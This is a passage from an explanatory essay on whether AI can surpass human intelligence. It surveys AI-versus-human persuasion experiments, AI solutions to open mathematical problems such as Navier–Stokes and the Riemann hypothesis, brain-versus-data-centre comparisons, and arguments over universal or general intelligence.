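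Individual persuaders within each human group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and even the coached debaters gained only five points more than random members of the public. AI averaged about 13 points, although the human results alone might have suggested that nobody could achieve more than about ten in a short conversation. As with move 37 in Go, the experts' similar performance did not show that they had reached the ceiling.

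Practice with the machine helped less than it did in Go. The debaters who returned for coaching spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then used about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. Eight hours is very little compared with the years that Go professionals have spent studying engines.

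Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims.

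Narayanan and Kapoor were right, at least here, that speed is the main human limitation, but wrong to expect it to matter little in persuasion. When slowed down, the AI argued about as well as a world-class debater, so its lead at full speed came from how much it could say in the time.

However, the experiment did not test people under the most favourable conditions that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. Each persuader worked alone and could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and acknowledge that the rules may have slowed people down. A team with a library of prepared arguments, the kind of simple tool Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their prediction, could deliver many more claims per minute.

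### Persuading people against their own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns persuading people to act against their own interest, but participants can change their opinion about a policy without giving anything up. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the prediction because it involved money. After talking with either an AI system or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

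That is a wide margin, but it doesn't meet the self-interest condition. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The new test had the same weakness and a twentieth of the money at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call it low-stakes. Someone who gives 20 pence to help children may fully endorse doing so, whereas the prediction is about acts such as handing savings to a fraudster. Few ethics committees would approve a realistic experiment on such acts.

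The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but these experiments didn't test that. They also paired strangers in text chats, so they don't show whether AI could out-persuade a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

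*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the original essay, lists the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion among its "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified" predictions. As of December 2026, neither has clearly failed. The forecasting prediction has held because AI has only roughly matched the best human forecasters so far, and it could fail within a year or two. The persuasion prediction has held because it includes a condition about self-interest. Without that condition, the result against debaters and canvassers would have refuted it for text conversations.

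Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position more generally in a companion essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They present it as a worldview opposed to the one behind predictions of superintelligence, and they tell readers who adopted it because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood it. A single result, whether a disappointing model or an impressive tournament performance, is presumably weak evidence for or against the worldview. But their forecasting prediction is specific enough to test separately, and a clear AI win over a team of current superforecasters on questions about elections and wars would refute it.

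## How far AI has gone past people in open-ended problems

In 2026, AI systems began regularly answering mathematical questions that nobody had answered before, with varying amounts of human help. These results are the best evidence so far of how much room there is above human performance in an open-ended field, because forecasting contests only compare AI systems with people on questions that both can answer. However, most of the results came from AI companies, which disclosed little about their systems' failures.

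### Why mathematics has no ceiling

A correct proof is the best possible result on a single mathematical problem. Mathematics as a whole has no such limit, because no procedure can settle every statement and people can always pose harder problems than the ones they have solved.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer program can settle every mathematical statement. Suppose a program D could. It could then decide, for any program, whether that program eventually stops. But someone could write a program Q that uses D to check whether Q itself will stop, and then does the opposite of D's result. D would be wrong about Q, so D cannot exist.

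A similar argument shows that there are always harder problems. For consistent axioms that cover ordinary arithmetic, no formula can use the length of a provable statement to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, because some provable statements will need longer proofs than the formula allows. If such a formula existed, a computer could find out whether any given statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to the limit, and a version of Turing's argument shows that no computer can do this.

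Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, leave some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from them. This may affect problems that mathematicians care about, such as the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how few colours can cover a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the standard axioms might not determine which.

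These limits apply to machines too. A more intelligent system would never run out of problems, but we can't infer from this how many more of them it could solve.

### Why tests with known answers fall short

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a benchmark called FrontierMath. Its Tiers 1 to 4 consist of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with research-level mathematics in Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI score on Tier 4 was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch corrected the benchmark between those dates, so the first score is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a revised set of 43.

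Progress was clearly very fast, but FrontierMath scores can't show how far AI has gone past people, because people already knew the answers. A system that only just matched the problems' authors would score close to 100%, and so would one that could do a century of new mathematics in a week. A system can even lose marks for a correct answer if the author's answer is wrong, and Epoch's correction addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. The test can still show an advantage in breadth, since one system solved problems from many authors who may not have been able to solve one another's.

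Open problems remove this limit, but they have no known answer to check a solution against. One option is to choose problems whose answers are easy to check once found, such as a graph with unusual properties. Most open problems, however, ask for a proof of a general statement. Such a proof can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended one.

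A correct proof shows what AI can do, but not how often it succeeds. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, warned in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also complained that companies often leave out costs, the amount of human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented arguments that OpenAI said its model had generated, while people helped prepare the manuscripts. OpenAI claimed that each result cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not disclose how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

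### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch designed FrontierMath Erdős to answer some of these complaints. Its problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were open in August 2026. For the benchmark, he chose the 68 he considered most interesting and apparently most difficult. Bloom had previously criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques.

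Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models. Each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought its total to five solved problems.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
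|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets whose subsets all have different sums | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | prime factors of sums | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | trees contained in larger networks | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | networks that avoid a given pattern | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

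Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which different selections of numbers always have different sums. With *n* numbers, doubling in this way makes the largest number 2^(*n*−1), or half of 2^*n*. The largest number can be slightly smaller in other sets. In {3, 5, 6, 7}, which also has four numbers and no repeated sums, it is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if *n* is large enough.

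More attempts helped with a few problems. Astra will usually fail on its first try at a problem it solves one time in three, so its official score of two understates what it could do. But Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, all unsuccessful. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail would be only about 3%. Most of the remaining problems were therefore well beyond Astra at those budgets, although some of the difficulty may lie in writing the proofs in Lean. An earlier AI solution to Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library did not yet contain a result the proof relied on.

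Astra's repeated successes give some evidence about why people missed the answers. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom think that its six disproofs of problem 74 include three distinct arguments, as do its four proofs of problem 126, so solving either problem evidently did not depend on a single, extremely rare idea. The disproof of problem 74 also uses only elementary methods. Erdős and his colleagues had suspected the opposite answer, so mathematicians may have spent most of their effort looking for an example that doesn't exist. If so, their mistaken belief hid a real result, and it resembles the shared habits that AlphaGo's move 37 exposed in Go.

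Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release earlier that month, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), which contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many of the manuscripts included Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. The release shows that AI can now produce new mathematics on a large scale, but it omits the number of failed attempts and their cost, so the success rate is unknown. The 51 problems still open in late October suggest that AI systems can surpass the best human results on some problems and still be far from solving everything people care about.

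### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

∇ · *u* = 0

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure divided by its density, *ν* its viscosity (a kind of internal friction) and *f* any outside force. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly could still reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

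OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the prize's official statement allows.

OpenAI used large groups of agents, which are copies of an AI model that can run code, read documents and exchange messages. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful findings between groups. The successful group included about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have worked a total of 880,000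 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

The gain clearly came partly from speed and quantity. The agents also built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed. Their method did not produce the smooth outside force that the prize requires, and overcoming that obstacle was the AI system's main contribution. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

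OpenAI also began only after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. A research team that hears such a rumour learns where effort is likely to succeed, even without details. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI's system had also drawn on their drafts. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release.

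The proof has been checked extensively, but the checking is incomplete. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is probably correct, but the written explanation still needs work.

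The version without an outside force is less certain. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on it on 20 November but had not yet released numerical data that others need to check a key step.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. This 1859 conjecture is about the zeros of a function, which determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The estimate for primes below a trillion is about 37.6 billion, and if the hypothesis is true, it is off by at most about 1.1 million. Many published results assume the hypothesis, so a proof also establishes them.

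Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude, which had already produced a smaller result in August, during a 54-hour session that began as an attempt to settle the hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, one person talked to a coordinating copy of the model, which sent written instructions to other copies. These instructions usually included testing ideas on a similar function for which the hypothesis is false, since any argument that also "proved" the hypothesis for that function had to contain a mistake.

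For the November proof, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge admitted he was not yet expert in, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026). The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

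The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. This makes an error very unlikely.

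Five days after the release, other Anthropic researchers used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026), less than 1% of its original length. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, which connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size.

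This is the strongest candidate for an idea that people would not have had. The problem was the most famous in mathematics, so a lack of attention can't explain why it stayed open for 167 years. But nobody can test whether people would have had the idea without AI, and a person chose the direction. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, released an incomplete proof by a different approach on the same day. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem that's baffled mathematicians* reports that people using AI have since found possible problems in it. If Masullo can repair the proof, it would show that a person could also have solved the problem without AI, though after nearly 12 years of work.

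The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such results are not real progress, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, AI has not yet gone past people here, because nobody fully understands the argument. But if the task is to find out whether the hypothesis is true, Alpöge and Claude did something no person had managed. The objection also weakens as mathematicians work through the proof and explain its ideas.

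The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### Problems that needed more work

One gain that came largely from effort was in Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces. Its Millennium problem is to prove first that the theory is mathematically sound and second that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part on 26 October. A committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI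 had not yet released.

The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had faced no obvious obstacle but was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, too few experts were willing to do the work, and AI could supply the equivalent of many more.

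On the same day, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that no algorithm can solve certain hard problems in less than exponential time. Experts were still working out the consequences in November. If the disproof holds, some of the apparent limits on how fast problems can be solved were based on a false assumption, though Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem about chess does not depend on the hypothesis.

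### Algorithms and code

AI systems can also improve the methods that computers use. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the usual method, because each of the 16 entries in the answer needs four. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that, applied twice, reduces the total to 49. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a program that searches for better algorithms by writing code, found a method for complex numbers that uses 48.

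Removing one multiplication in 49 saves only about 2%, but the saving compounds when a program divides a large matrix into smaller ones and repeats the method. For a matrix with 1,024 rows, five rounds of division leave (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications. Hassabis calls the discovery AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment". A computer can check such a method almost instantly, so AlphaEvolve can try and discard far more candidates than a person could. The method was new, but AlphaEvolve probably found it largely because it could try so many.

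Anthropic reports a larger gain on the task of speeding up the code used to train a small AI model. It says a skilled person takes four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. These figures are self-reported, and the 13-fold difference compares the model with one person working for a day or less. The best possible human result would come from a team of specialists with as much time as they wanted, so the difference doesn't establish 13-fold headroom above people. As with AlphaEvolve's task, feedback is quick, since anyone can run the new code and time it.

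### Why open-ended work might reward intelligence more than games

A player who reaches perfect play in a game has nothing left to gain, but a researcher can use the solution to one problem to work on the next. OpenAI's agents did this when they went from fluids without viscosity to Navier–Stokes. A proof or an algorithm is also useful to more people than a won game, which mainly benefits the winner.

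Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* adds that small differences in ability compound in complex projects. A less able programmer might make a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long over each one, so the project takes four times as long. With five levels of planning and a factor of two at each, it would take 32 times as long.

The essay illustrates the value of a good plan with a puzzle about two cyclists who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour. A fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. One way to find how far it flies is to add up every leg of its journey:

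12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 15 miles

It is much easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Someone who sees the short solution doesn't need to be good at adding infinite series.

If the compounding argument is right, the advantage should be greatest on long, difficult and unfamiliar projects. The evidence from mathematics fits this prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI companies can run thousands of copies of a moderately able mathematician. The argument also assumes that better decisions speed up every level of a project, but in much of science and engineering the speed of some levels depends on something else.

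### Experiments, data and harder ideas

Suppose thinking takes up two-thirds of the time a research project needs, and experiments take the rest. If a machine makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes a third as long as before. In general, if thinking is a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

The speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. A thousandfold speed-up would require thinking to make up more than 99.9% of the work.

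Second Thoughts considers both a threefold and a thousandfold advantage possible for a superintelligent system doing AI research. The smaller figure is more plausible if progress depends on a long series of routine experiments, each of which has to finish before anyone can plan the next. The larger one is more plausible if researchers regularly miss breakthroughs they could have found in existing data. In that case, a more intelligent researcher would need fewer experiments as well as less time to think about them.

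According to the essay, people missed the idea of natural selection even though the evidence was all around them long before Charles Darwin. It adds that physicists commonly think general relativity might have come much later without Albert Einstein, because existing observations did not require it. Still, a million Einsteins working together would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

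In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks how much extra intelligence adds when other factors limit progress. Cells and animals take time to grow, data may not exist, laws and institutions restrict what people can try, and some outcomes are chaotic or physically impossible. He expects an intelligent system to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments, but not around the laws of physics.

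These limits mostly don't apply to mathematics, so AI's progress there is a poor guide to how quickly it could advance medicine or engineering. They also apply less to code that people can test in minutes. An AI system that greatly outperforms people at proofs and algorithms might therefore have a much smaller lead in fields where evidence arrives slowly.

Even in mathematics, progress may become harder as people and machines solve the more accessible problems. Witten thinks the second part of the Yang–Mills problem is much harder than the first because it has nothing comparable to Balaban's work to build on, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Mathematics also involves more than solving problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their 68-problem benchmark does not test the ability to find good questions, which in much of mathematics is harder than answering them.

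## Whether the human mind is itself near a limit

Results in chess, forecasting and mathematics each show how much room there is above people in one task, but other arguments don't depend on any particular task. Some writers compare brains and computers as physical objects, or ask how likely it is that evolution stopped near the highest possible intelligence. Their opponents argue that people can already understand anything that has an explanation, or that human power never came mainly from individual intelligence.

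The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which helps to sort these arguments. According to Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing thinking system, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

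### Brains and data centres

Shane Legg compared the brain with a large data centre in the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). The last column below gives ratios calculated from his rough figures.

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 1 million |
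| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

Legg concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. Luke Muehlhauser had made a similar comparison in *Plenty of Room Above Us*. He put the top speed of signals in the brain at 75 metres per second, which still makes a machine's signals about four million times faster. He added that the brain can't quickly perform any computation of more than about a hundred sequential steps. A neuron that fires 200 times a second can fire only a hundred times in half a second, so the brain must do much of its work in parallel. A computer can work in parallel and carry out billions of steps in sequence.

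The figures for frequency and signal speed support the possibility of a speed superintelligence. A machine that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. The figures don't show that anyone can build such a machine, because a computer may need far more steps than a brain to reach the same idea.

Power and size mainly support a collective superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* imagines an AI that uses one kilowatt per copy, about a hundred times as much as a brain. Legg's data centre could power 200,000 of these copies. The commenter thinks the extra electricity would hardly matter, because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the energy they use. A copied program also starts with everything the original has learned, whereas each new mathematician needs about twenty years of education.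 OpenAI already relied on copying when it ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem.

The comparison gives much weaker support for a quality superintelligence. A sperm whale's brain is several times as heavy as a person's, but whales don't do physics. The brain also uses its resources well, so the ratios exaggerate the machine's advantage. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimated that the brain can move information around internally at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second, a standard measure for supercomputers. The top of that range was about ten times the rate of the best machines of the time, which used megawatts of power. According to *Brain Efficiency*, the energy the brain uses to send signals is within about a factor of ten of the physical minimum for its layout. A machine can therefore gain far more by being bigger and faster than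 by being more energy-efficient.

Legg expects machines to go far beyond people in reasoning, but says that computational complexity might prevent them from doing much better at some tasks.

### The first species to build a civilisation

Muehlhauser calls the human level of intelligence an accident of evolution. It depends, for example, on how fast neurons can fire and how large a skull can pass through the birth canal, neither of which constrains a machine.

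A participant in a LessWrong discussion started by DragonGod extends the evolutionary argument, inferring that people have roughly the minimum intelligence that a civilisation requires. Human mental abilities have hardly changed in 20,000 years, so on an evolutionary timescale people built civilisations almost as soon as they could. Their slightly less intelligent ancestors lived for millions of years without building one. The participant compares people to the first amphibians that crawled onto a beach, whose descendants became far better at living on land.

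The timing is the weakest part of this argument. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and farming then began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. A change in climate or a growing population would explain this better than a small increase in intelligence. If so, our ancestors passed the minimum intelligence needed long before they farmed, and people may be well above it. But this gives no reason to think they are near the maximum. Evolution favoured people who could survive and raise children, and it would be a coincidence if it had also produced the best possible physicists.

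Some people also cite differences between individuals as evidence that evolution has not made brains optimal. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argues that John von Neumann was far more capable than most people with a similar brain. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why such comparisons can mislead. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move. A slow car may have a broken fuel tank that takes an afternoon to repair, even though designing the first rocket car took centuries of engineering.

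In the same way, harmful mutations might cause much of the variation in human intelligence. If so, von Neumann may have had fewer of them rather than a better design. His example would then show how far most people fall short of the best human, but headroom is measured upward from the best human. Grace was disputing a different conclusion, that AI would move quickly from the level of the least able people to that of the most able. She said in the comments that she still thought AI far beyond human abilities was likely.

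The comparison with chimpanzees is more useful because it involves a change of design. Sotala cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evidently, small improvements in thinking did not each require an exponentially larger brain. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of better brains from the effect of language and culture, and those who argue against much room above human intelligence give culture most of the credit.

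### What machines could improve in human expertise

Sotala makes a more specific case for quality superintelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn, from small amounts of data, which actions will best achieve a goal. He uses research on human experts to identify pattern recognition and mental simulation as two parts of this ability that machines could improve on.

Experts usually recognise what to do without comparing all the options. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He hadn't known there was a basement and had noticed only that the fire didn't match the pattern he had learned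 from earlier fires.

People need good feedback to learn such patterns. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions with reliable expertise, and parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those without it. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right and may never face the same kind of case again.

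People can therefore perform poorly in a field either because it has stable patterns but gives each worker little feedback, or because it has no stable patterns. In the first case, a machine that learns from everyone's cases could do much better than any one worker. In the second, more data will not help. Sotala notes that Daniel Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts and the future prices of individual shares in the second group. Even where patterns exist, a machine gains nothing from using more data than the right decision requires.

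Experts rely on mental simulation when a situation is unfamiliar. According to Klein, people's simulations usually include about three causes and six steps. In one of his examples, a professor predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. The professor got much of it right but did not foresee that the government would be cautious about closing unproductive factories. Less skilled experts named two variables and could not simulate anything.

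A simulation quickly becomes harder to keep in mind as it includes more causes, because each one can affect the others. Three causes form three pairs, and ten form 45. Computer models can already handle thousands of variables, though Sotala says that combining different kinds of knowledge in one flexible simulation would take much more memory and computing power. He also expects a machine to benefit from investigating several parts of a question at once. In the tournaments he reviews, teams of forecasters did better than individuals, even though each member had to read much of the same material and could share ideas only as fast as people write and read.

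Sotala argues that a small improvement in simulation might have a large effect. Superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days ahead than other participants were about events 100 days ahead. They often spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others.

His argument has two weaknesses. First, a machine would need better methods as well as more storage to improve on human working memory. Sotala mentions research suggesting that differences in working memory partly reflect how well people separate relevant from irrelevant information. Second, people are good at learning from little data, which is the ability in his definition. Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that a form of memory missing from AI models helps people learn from few examples, and in 2025 he still listed learning new skills over time among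 AI's weaknesses.

Later results support the argument better in mathematics than in forecasting. Sotala suggested that a system combining formal proof software with learned intuition might become superhuman at mathematics, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. He also expected larger simulations to give machines an advantage in forecasting, but so far machines have only matched the best human forecasters.

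### Whether people can already understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and argues that a mind able to create explanations can, with enough time and memory, understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, no machine could have ideas that people could never understand. *Ted Chiang's Understand*, an episode of the podcast DYEL about a story of enhanced intelligence, asks whether the theory implies that the least intelligent person you know could make new discoveries in quantum physics.

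DragonGod defends a similar position on LessWrong. People can't keep a very large concept in their heads, but they can write parts of it down or use a computer. In his view, people have a general ability to learn, which chimpanzees lack, and there is no higher kind of mind than one with this ability.

Another participant asks whether this is true of someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. If universality begins at some exact point, its defenders should be able to say where. If it comes in degrees, there may be degrees above the most intelligent people. A third objection is that an ant's brain might also be able to run any program, given unlimited time and memory, but nobody expects an ant to learn algebra. DragonGod answers that the brain's learning method matters, not the range of programs it could run in theory.

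Even if Deutsch is right, the headroom could be enormous, because universality doesn't limit how long understanding takes. Long multiplication of two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million single-digit multiplications, as well as the additions. A person who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need nearly 12 days for the multiplications alone. People understand multiplication completely, but machines do it far faster. DragonGod accepts a version of this point and thinks an AI system that had a larger memory and could follow many lines of thought at once might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take people centuries.

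Deutsch's claim therefore rules out only a quality superintelligence whose thoughts no person could ever follow. It allows speed and collective superintelligence. It also concerns understanding an idea more than finding it. Fan Hui, for example, saw the point of AlphaGo's move 37 within seconds, although professionals had learned to avoid moves of that kind.

### The dispute over general intelligence

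In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public over whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said that people are highly specialised and think they are general only because they can't imagine most of the problems they would fail to solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He added that people had invented chess and modern aircraft with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

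LeCun answered that they mostly disagreed about words. He said a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but would be extremely inefficient at nearly all of them, which matters in a game such as chess when time is limited.

He also offered a counting argument. Suppose a brain receives *n* signals, each on or off, and has to answer yes or no. There are 2^*n* possible combinations of signals, so 2^(2^*n*) possible rules for answering. With three signals there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. If it took 10¹⁶ bits to describe all the connections in a brain, brains could follow at most 2^(10¹⁶) rules. With 54 signals there are already more possible rules than that, and the optic nerve has about a million fibres.

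The calculation shows that no brain is universal in this sense, but the same is true of any machine anyone could build. Nearly all the rules are random lists of answers with no pattern to learn. LeCun's point about inefficiency is better evidence of room above human intelligence. Hassabis's reply does not contradict it, since he accepts that Magnus Carlsen has limited time and memory and doesn't play perfectly.

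The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further than LeCun, calling the concept of general intelligence meaningless in a debate on Aaronson's blog. He accepts *g*, a statistical measure of what people's scores on different intelligence tests have in common, but compares it to horsepower, which describes a car without explaining how it works. Aaronson passed on a reader's question about whether *g* might extend well beyond the highest human level. Pinker's comparison allows for that, since an engineer can build a more powerful engine than any that exists. But it suggests that one number may describe a machine's intelligence poorly if its abilities don't rise and fall together the way people's tend to.

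Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, agree in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is not a single quantity. They point out that the same is true of animal intelligence, yet people are far more capable than chimpanzees.

### Intelligence and shared knowledge

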